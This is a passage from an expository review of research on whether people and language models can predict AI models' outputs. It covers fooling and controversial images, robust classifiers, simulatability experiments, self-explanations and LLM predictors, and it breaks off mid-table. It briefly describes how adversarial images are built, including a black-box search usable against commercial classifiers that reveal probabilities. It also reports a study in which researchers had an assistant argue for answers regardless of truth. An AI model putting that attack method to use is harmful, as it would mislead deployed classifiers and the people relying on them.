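The two groups that chose from all 48 labels did equally well, although only one was trying to predict the machine. Zhou and Firestone see this as a sign that people and machines classify such images in similar ways. The scores are also poor evidence that people understood the machine, because they apparently matched it by saying what each picture looked like.

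### How strong the agreement was

The figures of 80 and 90 per cent are the shares of participants who scored above chance, not the rates at which they agreed with the machine. Someone who guesses among 48 labels on 48 images gets one right on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 per cent of people choosing at random would pass by this method. The real participants passed much more often, so they were not just guessing. But they matched the machine on only about five of the 48 images on average, and none of the 335 people whose answers counted in these two experiments matched it on half.

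Firestone replied in his review of Dujmović and colleagues' critique, and the journal published the review alongside their paper. He wrote that he and Zhou had set out to refute a claim by the people who made the fooling images, who had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He compared this to the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, which is false if 95 per cent of dieters lose some weight, however little each loses. Low average agreement would therefore be compatible with his conclusion.

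The two sides also disagree about what the agreement between people and the network shows. Dujmović and colleagues found that much of it came from a few images, including one that looked like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, people did no better than chance. The researchers suspected that people were using colours and curves to rule out unlikely labels. To test this, they took ten of the images and offered four labels for each. When the three alternatives to the network's label came at random from the original set, people chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose alternatives that fitted the same visible features, this fell to 28.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For example, the network labelled an image with a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had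 been more than 99 per cent confident in its labels when all 1,000 were available, including these alternatives.

The choice of images mattered just as much. The program that made the fooling images had produced five for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of the five looked most and least like the object. A new group did well above chance on the images judged most like the object, and another group did worse than chance on those judged least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made their own images by altering static until a network was more than 99 per cent confident. People matched these to labels no better than chance overall, and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

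Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that if an image contains visible noise and fools many accurate classifiers, people will tend to think it resembles the wrong label the classifiers gave it. Dujmović and colleagues tried 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. People again did well at picking the networks' label when the other labels were random, but did slightly worse than chance when the other labels fitted the same features. This supports the conjecture only in a weak sense. The images look more like the networks' labels than like most other things, but people can easily find something else the images resemble.

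The number of possible answers also affects how impressive a score looks. If participants know the machine's label for some images and guess on the rest, a score of 74 per cent with two labels to choose from means that they know the label for 48 per cent of the images, while a score of 10 per cent with 48 labels means that they know it for 8 per cent. The images and the machine are the same in both cases. Participants probably knew few labels outright and could only narrow down the options, which is usually enough to choose between two labels when the wrong one is picked at random.

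Zhou and Firestone are right that most of these images mean something to people, but the critique by Dujmović and colleagues matters more for a prediction test. They deliberately chose labels that would tempt people, so the participants' low scores are not a neutral measure of agreement with the network. But someone who understood the network would have picked its label whatever the alternatives were, and the participants could not do this.

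### Making two models disagree

To make an adversarial image, the attacker has to assume what the right answer is. If the changes to a picture of an elephant are large enough, people may see a clock in it too, and then "clock" is no longer a mistake by the model. Golan and colleagues avoid this problem by using images that two models classify differently. If one model identifies a digit as a 7 and the other as a 3, and each rules out the other's answer, at least one of them is wrong, whatever people see.

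To make such an image, they choose two models, A and B, and a label for each, such as 7 for A and 3 for B. They start with random noise and calculate a score:

min { *p*<sub>A</sub>(7), 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>(3), *p*<sub>B</sub>(3), 1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>(7) }

Here *p*<sub>A</sub>(7) is model A's probability that the image contains a 7. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if A gives a high probability to 7 and a low one to 3, and B does the reverse. If A gives 95 per cent to 7 and 5 per cent to 3, while B gives 80 per cent to 3 and 10 per cent to 7, the four numbers are 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, and the score is 0.80. If B gave only 5 per cent to 3, the score would be 0.05. The researchers then change the pixels step by step to raise the score. When it stops rising, they keep the image if the score is at least 0.75. The search sometimes fails, and it always fails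 if the two models apply both labels to exactly the same images.

Golan and colleagues tested how well models predict people's judgements, rather than the reverse, to find out which models perceive images as people do. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. The researchers compared these ratings with the outputs of nine models. They then did the same with 60 people and seven models that classify small photographs.

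The digit model that best matched people's ratings had learned what each digit looks like, while most of the others had learned only how to tell digits apart. The best photograph model had learned both. But no model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. People could not recognise anything in many of the images that divided two ordinary classifiers, so both models were wrong. In the Zuckerman Institute's interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says his group usually finds that all its current models are wrong.

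The models ranked differently on normal images. The digit model that did best overall was worse than the ordinary classifiers at predicting how people rated normal digits, and a different photograph model did best on normal photographs.

Controversial images can also separate models that make similar predictions on random images. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models' predictions of how different the two faces in a pair would look to people. The models' predictions overlapped on random faces, but each model's were clearly distinct on faces that the researchers had optimised to make the models disagree.

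### Robust classifiers

Adversarial training can make a classifier harder to fool. Developers alter the training images slightly, in whatever way most misleads the model, and train it to give the correct label anyway. A classifier that resists small changes to images is called robust. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust classifiers also place the boundaries between categories where people do.

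Earlier images that divided robust models were often unrecognisable. Reznik and colleagues regard these as a less direct test, because a classifier is trained to tell objects apart, not to detect that there is no object, so they used an image generator trained on photographs to draw objects. For each image, they picked two of four robust classifiers and assigned each a different label from a list of eight, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program proposed 22 lists of 130 numbers, the generator turned each list into a picture, and both classifiers processed the pictures. The program then made new lists similar to the most successful ones, for up to 500 rounds. It needs only the classifiers' probabilities, so it would also work on a commercial model with secret internals, as long as the company reveals those probabilities.

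Four classifiers form six pairs. The researchers kept the three best images for each pair of classifiers and each of 56 ordered pairs of labels, which gave 1,008 images. In the examples they display, each the most divisive of its three, the classifiers gave their assigned labels an average probability of 99 per cent. This figure ignores every label except the two in question, so a classifier that gave "lion" 30 per cent, "race car" 0.3 per cent and the rest to other labels would also count as 99 per cent certain.

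Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so that ten people saw each one. They had to choose between the same two labels and say whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| What the researchers used to predict a person's choice | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images built to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images built to divide two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
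| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the images | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine people who saw the image | 85.0–86.8% |

The result in the first row partly reflects the test's design. The two classifiers always chose opposite labels, so every human answer matched exactly one of them, and the average for the four had to be 50 per cent. An individual classifier's score could still have been far from 50. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent. In the real data, none of the four stood out. Ambiguous images do not explain this, because agreement stayed near 50 per cent even on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

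The other two classifier rows are a fairer measure of how far robust classifiers differ from people on these images, because nobody built the images to mislead those classifiers. On average, the 17 other classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree with people noticeably more often.

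The participants named pictures and did not predict classifiers, but their answers can be treated as predictions. Anyone who assumed a classifier would choose the same label they did would have been right about half the time on images built to divide that classifier from another, even when they were certain. Using a different classifier as a guide might not have helped much, because two of the 17 classifiers agreed with each other on only 67.2 per cent of the images, about as often as they agreed with people. The study does not show whether someone who had examined a classifier's past outputs could have done better.

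### Choosing inputs for a prediction test

A tester can use the same method to compare two explanations of one model, by treating each explanation as a model and looking for inputs on which they imply different outputs. For the invented fish model, the explanations "it detects fish" and "it detects fingers" conflict on a photograph of a hand holding a mug, so running the model once on that photograph can count against one of them.

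Suppose the two explanations conflict on 2 per cent of the photographs that people normally give the model. A random sample of 100 would contain about two such photographs, while a tester could build or select 100 of them. If the model detects fingers, someone who believes that it detects fish will get all 100 wrong, yet would be right on 98 per cent of the photographs in normal use. The score of zero shows that the explanation is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the mistake matters.

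The ease of the search is also poor evidence of how often such images occur. A program that tests thousands of candidates can find an image that nobody would come across in years of use, so a failure on that image is evidence against a worst-case claim about the model but hardly affects a claim about its average behaviour. The change in rankings that Golan and colleagues found shows that the best predictor on built images may not be the best on ordinary ones.

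A tester who wants both efficiency and an estimate of frequency can search through real inputs. For example, the tester could collect 10,000 random photographs from normal use and work out what each explanation predicts for them, without running the model. If the explanations conflict on 200, the tester runs the model on a random 50 of those. If the finger explanation is right on 40 and the fish explanation on 10, they would be right on about 160 and 40 of the 200, respectively. The difference in accuracy is about 120 photographs in 10,000, or 1.2 percentage points. This does not give either explanation's total accuracy, since both could be wrong on photographs where they agree. To measure that, the tester also has to run the model on a random sample of the rest.

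Images built for a test also have to fall inside the domain the predictor stated, because a failure on television static does not refute a claim about photographs. The tester should decide in advance how to select the images and which answers to offer, because Dujmović and colleagues could move people's scores from well above chance to below it by changing only the images. For images that divide people, the tester also needs to know what share of people chose each label.

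Finally, the tester can ask a separate group to simply name the same images, as Zhou and Firestone did, and set the pass mark above that group's score.

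## Measuring how well people predict

A group that only names the test images can set a pass mark, but it cannot show whether an explanation of the model helps people predict its behaviour. Hase and Bansal designed the first experiment to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. Later researchers have copied parts of their procedure and criticised other parts.

### The procedure

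Their forward simulation test has two rounds. In the first, participants study 16 examples, each with the correct label and the model's output, and then predict the output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. In the second, they study the same 16 examples with explanations added and predict the same new inputs again.

For the invented fish model, the explanations could be heat maps, which colour the parts of a photograph that most influenced the output. After the first round, a participant might think the model detects fish. In the second, she might notice the colour is always on fingers, and change her prediction for a hand holding a mug from "not a fish" to "fish".

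In the counterfactual test, participants see each edited input together with the original input, the original's correct label and the model's output for the original. They have no separate examples to study. In the second round, they also get an explanation of that output.

If people predict 70 per cent of outputs correctly before they see explanations and 76 per cent afterwards, the simulatability gain is 6 percentage points. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the second figure by the first, giving 76/70, or about 1.09. Neither measure accounts for how much room people had to improve, unlike the normalised gain described in the next section.

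### Ruling out other causes

Hase and Bansal used inputs on which the model is right half the time, so a participant who simply gave the right labels would score only 50 per cent. But a participant could still score well by always giving the same answer if the model favoured one label. Suppose the model gets 50 of 100 film reviews wrong and calls all 50 positive. If it also calls 25 of the other 50 positive, a participant who always answers "positive" would score 75 per cent. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs for each label. In the counterfactual test, about half of the edits changed the output, so repeating the original output would also score about 50 per cent.

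The drawback of balancing is that participants see far more mistakes than they would in normal use. The film-review model was right about 81 per cent of the time. If people predict 80 per cent of its right outputs and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, they would score 70 per cent on a balanced test but 76 per cent on ordinary reviews (0.81 × 80 + 0.19 × 60). Reporting the two rates separately lets readers work out either figure.

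Explanations can also reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal counted three earlier studies that tested participants on the same items they had used for explanations. Their forward test uses different items for each. In the counterfactual test, each explanation is for an output the participant already knows.

Hase and Bansal wrote that any improvement in the second round could come only from the explanations. Colin and colleagues disagreed, because the same people always took the test first without explanations and then with them. By the second round, participants had studied the examples twice and thought about every test input once, so practice could have raised their scores. Colin and colleagues avoided this by assigning different people to each condition. They also gave one group heat maps that did not depend on the model and marked only eye-catching parts of the picture. If those had raised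 accuracy too, the cause would have been extra attention, not information about the model.

Another option is to keep both rounds and add a group that repeats the test without explanations. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) did this in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, where 246 people rated a chatbot's traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. Everyone first completed a session without help. In the second session, a third again had no help, while the others saw a display of the chatbot's internal activity. The groups had equal practice, so practice could not explain a difference between them.

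Participants also need a reason to try. He and colleagues paid 10 cents for each prediction within 10 per cent of GPT-4o's average choice, on top of a fixed fee of $2.70. Most of the other studies in this section paid everyone the same whatever they predicted. Paying for accuracy also gives people a reason to cheat by asking a chatbot, so He and colleagues recorded who copied text from the page. They found that 11 per cent did so at least once. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, instead asked participants at the end whether they had really tried, and promised to pay them either way. Of the 1,000 participants, they analysed the 930 who said yes and had solved a simple addition problem.

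### How many people and inputs a test needs

Suppose one person predicts 70 of 100 outputs correctly without explanations and another predicts 76 with them. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way, so a gain of 6 could easily be luck. Researchers commonly want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a true rise from 70 to 76 per cent, the number of independent predictions needed in each condition is

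(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.06² ≈ 855

If each person makes 32 predictions, that would be only 27 people per condition. But predictions by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The next table assumes that people's underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that an explanation helps everyone equally.

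| Design | People needed to detect a rise from 70 to 76% |
|---|---|
| Separate groups with and without explanations, 32 inputs each | about 70 per group |
| The same, with unlimited inputs | about 44 per group |
| One group, tested before and after on 32 inputs | about 26 |
| The same, plus a group that repeats the test without explanations | about 53 per group |

Testing the same people twice takes far fewer participants than testing separate groups, because comparing each person's two scores cancels out their general ability. Adding a group to control for practice brings the number of participants partway back up.

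The choice of inputs is another source of error, because an explanation might help a great deal with one film review and mislead people about the next. If the gain varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of 32 inputs alone can put the measured average off by about 7 points in either direction. The tester would need about 90 inputs to detect a gain of 6 points reliably, even with unlimited participants.

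A pilot study can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used one to choose the size of their first apartment experiment, which had about 250 people in each condition. They wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people's own price estimates were from the model's.

### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal had far fewer people because they tested them in person. Thirty-two undergraduates took 39 tests between them and made 2,166 predictions in each round. Some tests used a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Others used one that takes details such as a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year.

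Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five features with their weights, and Anchor gave a rule. The Prototype method showed the most similar example from a stored set and the features that made it similar. This method needs its own network, so people in that group were predicting the outputs of a slightly different model. The Decision Boundary method changed the input step by step until the output changed. The Composite combined all four.

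The table shows the simulatability gain in percentage points. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
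| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped people predict the model's behaviour on income records, and Prototype explanations helped them predict the effect of an edit. Combining four kinds of explanation produced no clear benefit.

Even the two positive results are uncertain. Of 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if the explanations were useless, and neither positive result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The other 18 results are too imprecise to show that explanations fail, with margins of error of 8 to 13 points either way. With a typical margin of 9.5 points, the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points. Hase and Bansal advise caution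 for this reason. Their results rule out very large benefits from most of these methods, but smaller, useful benefits remain possible.

One item shows how an explanation can help people predict a model's output. The review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model called it positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment". LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which suggested that the output would stay the same. Three of six predictions were right without explanations, compared with five of six with LIME or Prototype explanations.

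Another review began "A bittersweet film", and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes the output positive. The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", so the rule no longer applied. The right response would have been "cannot tell", but the test required a prediction. The output changed to negative, which only seven of 13 people predicted after seeing explanations of various kinds.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the Composite got the highest ratings, although the Composite had no clear effect on accuracy. Prototype explanations got the lowest average rating on income records. In the counterfactual test, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points. That range includes no relationship but also a fairly strong one, since 5 points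 per step would add up to 30 across the whole scale. Hase and Bansal therefore say only that they found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* similarly reports a near-zero correlation between ratings and precision.

### Giving people the whole model

LIME and Anchor simplify a model, so people who misjudge it may have received too little information. Slack and colleagues gave each participant the full workings of a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. Participants followed a diagram for the tree, and for the other two models they filled in a form that broke the arithmetic into steps. The inputs were numbers labelled only with letters, so nobody could use knowledge of the subject.

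After calculating one output, participants had to say what the model would output if one of the numbers changed. Slack and colleagues call this a "what if" question. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no form for repeating them. Someone guessing would be right half the time on each question and a quarter of the time on both.

| Model | Calculated the output correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Both correct |
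|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These scores are low for people who had the complete model in front of them. The group would score 60 per cent if one person in five did the sums correctly and the rest guessed. On the "what if" question about the neural network, people did not do clearly better than guessing once the researchers corrected for the 28 statistical tests they had considered. Some people needed more than half an hour for the neural network's first calculation.

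The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the calculation took more operations. It did for decision trees, but they found no clear trend for the other models. They also cite six experiments by Lage and colleagues with 900 people, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down but did not make them significantly less accurate. The gap between trees and the other models may therefore come partly from the format. Following a diagram takes no arithmetic, while the logistic regression form ended with an exponential that people had to type into a search engine.

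Lipton's strict definition of simulatability requires this kind of calculation, but most errors in it reflect people's arithmetic more than their grasp of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues set an easier task, in which participants saw 10 apartments with the model's prices and then guessed its prices for 12 others. Some participants saw a two-feature formula, others saw an eight-feature formula, and the remaining groups saw only the features and the resulting prices. The researchers built the two formulas to give the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in guessing had to come from how they presented the model.

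Seeing the formula helped people when it had two features, but people who saw the eight-feature formula guessed least accurately, doing worse than those who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in an experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. Showing people more of a model can therefore make them worse at predicting it, even when the information is accurate.

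### Heat maps for photographs

Colin and colleagues tested six ways of making heat maps. They recruited 1,150 people online, and their main comparisons used 723 who passed the checks, about 30 in each condition. Participants studied five photographs with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with fresh photographs. They could look back at the studied examples, because Hase and Bansal's participants had complained that such examples were hard to remember.

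The first of three tasks used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the accuracy of people's predictions in the last session for some conditions.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
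|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Heat map unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Saliency | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |

Over all three sessions, three of the six methods clearly improved predictions about huskies and wolves, and three did so for leaves. Only SmoothGrad clearly helped with both. None clearly helped with foxes, although a test with groups of 30 people could have missed a small benefit. Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on huskies and wolves is much larger than any gain Hase and Bansal measured. The unrelated heat maps produced no such gain, so extra attention cannot explain it.

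Colin and colleagues conclude from the results with unrelated heat maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That fits the results for foxes, but with leaves, people who saw these maps did slightly better than people who saw no explanation.

Their account of why the method failed on foxes is more persuasive. A heat map shows where the model finds its evidence but not what it finds there. If the map highlights the background of a wolf picture, people can notice the snow, but if it highlights a fox's ear, they can't tell whether the model uses the ear's length, shape or fur. Across the three tasks, the maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked more alike, though three tasks are too few to establish a general rule. By contrast, an automatic measure of faithfulness, based on how far the model's score falls when someone removes the highlighted pixels,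 did not identify the useful methods.

### Explanations in words

More recent tests use language models that explain their answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related questions, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

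Hong and Roth conclude that explanations helped people, but the gain was about 15 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. People's confidence rose much more. Someone who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be worse off, because they have less reason to check.

The way the researchers produced the second question had more influence on accuracy than the explanation did.

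| How the second question differed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |

When the new question was close to the old one, many participants predicted the same answer and were usually right. When the new question reversed an assumption, they did worse than guessing, and the explanation often did not mention the condition that had changed. How well people appear to predict GPT-4 therefore depends on which type of question the tester uses. Each type had only 100 predictions per round, so the small differences in gain between types mean little.

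Karny and colleagues tested people's ideas about a chatbot's general behaviour over a ten-minute conversation. They measured the chatbot's traits from its internal activity and compared these scores with people's ratings. Participants who saw the scores on screen gave more accurate ratings, by about a third of a standard deviation, and were less overconfident. However, some of them could see the display while making their predictions before the conversation, and the researchers graded those predictions against the same scores. Hase and Bansal tried to prevent this leak, and Karny and colleagues accept that these early predictions mainly test whether people understood the display. The study also does not show whether people could predict what the chatbot would write.

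Participants in *Neural Transparency* (2025), an earlier study of a similar display, wrote standing instructions for a chatbot and predicted its traits unaided. Their predictions correlated with the measured traits, but they consistently overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated sycophancy.

### Predicting from a model's past answers

Most users ask a chatbot some questions, notice which answers are right, and decide what else to ask it, without ever seeing a heat map or a formula. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) distinguished between predicting whether a program that answers questions about pictures will be correct and predicting which of its 1,000 possible answers it will give. Predicting whether it will be correct is enough for deciding whether to rely on it.

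In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this first kind of prediction. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and moral philosophy.

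For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. An answer about a television comedy, for example, was unlikely to affect what they expected of the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used those more often. BERT's predictions also suggested that people revise their estimates more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

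This way of judging a model can make a better model do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users learn to ask it only arithmetic questions. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who sees it succeed at the harder subject gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model answers 67 per cent of its questions correctly, while the first answers 100 per cent correctly.

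To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's estimated beliefs with the answers of eight language models. They scored the beliefs (higher is better) for users with different thresholds. A user with a threshold of 50 per cent gives the model any question they think it will probably get right, while one with a threshold of 99 per cent gives it only those they are almost certain it will get right. At the higher threshold, being confident in a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as doubting a right one.

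| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at 50 per cent and the worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

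The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions that the model gets wrong, and the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca corresponds to only one or two percentage points of confidence. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every question a 62 per cent chance would score between 0.38 and 0.39 for any model that is right 40 to 80 per cent of the time. The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's estimates, each based on one earlier answer, and nobody chose questions for the models. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse in use, but the table does not show that the effect was large for these models, which are now several generations old.

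The study records cases where individual predictions clearly failed. Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but lost track in an almost identical one. People who saw the first answer in each pair became more confident that it would get the second one right, which would usually have been a reasonable inference about a human.

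Other experiments also suggest that people judge AI systems by what they know about people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. He and colleagues repeated their experiment in September 2025 with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's economic choices instead of GPT-4o's. These participants relied on their own preferences about as much as the first group had, but their predictions were substantially more accurate.

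Past answers can be a good guide when the new question is of the same kind. Popowski and colleagues' participants learned to predict feed-ranking algorithms from examples alone, provided they recognised the concept behind the ranking. Feedback may also help with newer language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, participants who received feedback learned to adjust how much they relied on the assistant's advice. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, whether or not it was true, and did not pay participants for accuracy. They measured how far people changed their beliefs after a conversation, so the results do not show whether participants could have predicted which questions the assistant would get wrong when it chose its own answers.

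## Using language models in place of human predictors

Hase and Bansal's experiment was too small to detect a useful gain reliably. A large language model can make hundreds of thousands of predictions, so many researchers now use one in place of people. This lets them change an explanation, retest it the same day and compare many versions. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) point out in *ALMANACS* that other researchers have generated an explanation for every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL, far more than people could check.

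An LLM predictor gets a written prompt with the same information a person would get. The prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) contains a question, the target model's answer and explanation, a changed question, and a warning that the target model is sometimes wrong. The predictor has to give its prediction as one letter. The tester also runs the predictor without the explanation and compares the two scores. An LLM predictor can start each prediction afresh, which removes the practice effect that Colin and colleagues criticised in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

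### SimEvals and ALMANACS

An earlier method, SimEvals, used a small program instead of a language model. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained the program on inputs, explanations and the target model's outputs, then measured how well it predicted outputs for new inputs. If it predicted better with one explanation than with another, they took this as a sign that the first contained more useful information. They first compared the program with Hase and Bansal's participants on the income records.

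| Explanation | Program, 16 training examples | Program, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The order is the same for the program and for people, but the comparison is not quite fair because the program received an explanation for every test input. Hase and Bansal had withheld those explanations from people to avoid revealing the output.

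A new experiment, with 20 people per condition, was a better check. The program and the people had to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. With LIME, the program was right 99.7 per cent of the time and people 69.4 per cent. With SHAP, another method that scores features, the program did slightly better than with no explanation (64.9 against 60.3 per cent), while people did slightly worse (41.4 against 48.6 per cent). LIME's large advantage therefore appeared in both the program and people, but SHAP's small advantage appeared only in the program. Chen and colleagues recommend using the program only to choose which explanations to test on people.

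ALMANACS used GPT-4 as the predictor. Mills and colleagues did not want GPT-4 to succeed just because it knew the right answers. If the questions were about calculus and the target model usually got them right, a calculus textbook would improve predictions despite containing nothing about the model. The researchers therefore wrote yes-or-no questions without an objective answer, on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. They made each question by filling five gaps in a scenario, and some of the phrases they used appeared only in the test.

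GPT-4 estimated the probability that the target model would answer "yes" to each new question. It was given the ten most similar questions from a separate set, with the target model's probability of answering "yes" to each. In some runs, the ten examples came with explanations, such as the target model's own reasoning or a list of the most influential words. The score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logarithmic penalty introduced earlier minus the lowest penalty any forecast could get. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 90 per cent when the true probability is 70 per cent scores 0.15, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

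Without explanations, GPT-4's average score (lower is better) was 0.10 for one target model and 0.08 for the other. Across four kinds of explanation, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so none of them reliably helped. To check whether GPT-4 was unable to use explanations, Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula and wrote accurate explanations of it. GPT-4's score improved from 0.54 to 0.30 with a rough description of the formula and to 0.16 with its actual weights, so GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least of something simple.

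ALMANACS also includes predictions by ten people, each hired for 40 hours, on a sample of the questions. Overall, explanations made no clear difference to people's predictions either. However, some kinds helped people on the hiring questions, where GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 predicted better than people on nearly all the topics, probably because it learned more from the ten examples. A person could still learn from an explanation that repeats what GPT-4 has already worked out, so an explanation that fails in ALMANACS may still be useful to people.

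### Normalised gain

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested self-explanations, the target models' own accounts of their answers, on a much larger scale. Six of their seven datasets contain records about people, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may leave their jobs, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. They took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset and turned them into questions with two possible answers.

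Each of 18 target models answered the first question in a pair and explained its answer. Five LLM predictors then saw the first question, the answer and the second question, and predicted the target model's answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers averaged the predictors' accuracy and calculated a normalised gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

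If accuracy rises from 70 to 76 per cent, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.30 = 20 per cent, so the explanation removed a fifth of the errors. A rise from 90 to 92 per cent also gives 20 per cent. Normalising makes it easier to compare tests of different difficulty, but the measure becomes unstable when few errors remain. If accuracy starts at 98 per cent, a one-point change moves the normalised gain by 50 percentage points.

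The table shows six of the target models. For Qwen and Gemma, the last number in the name is the size in billions of parameters.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
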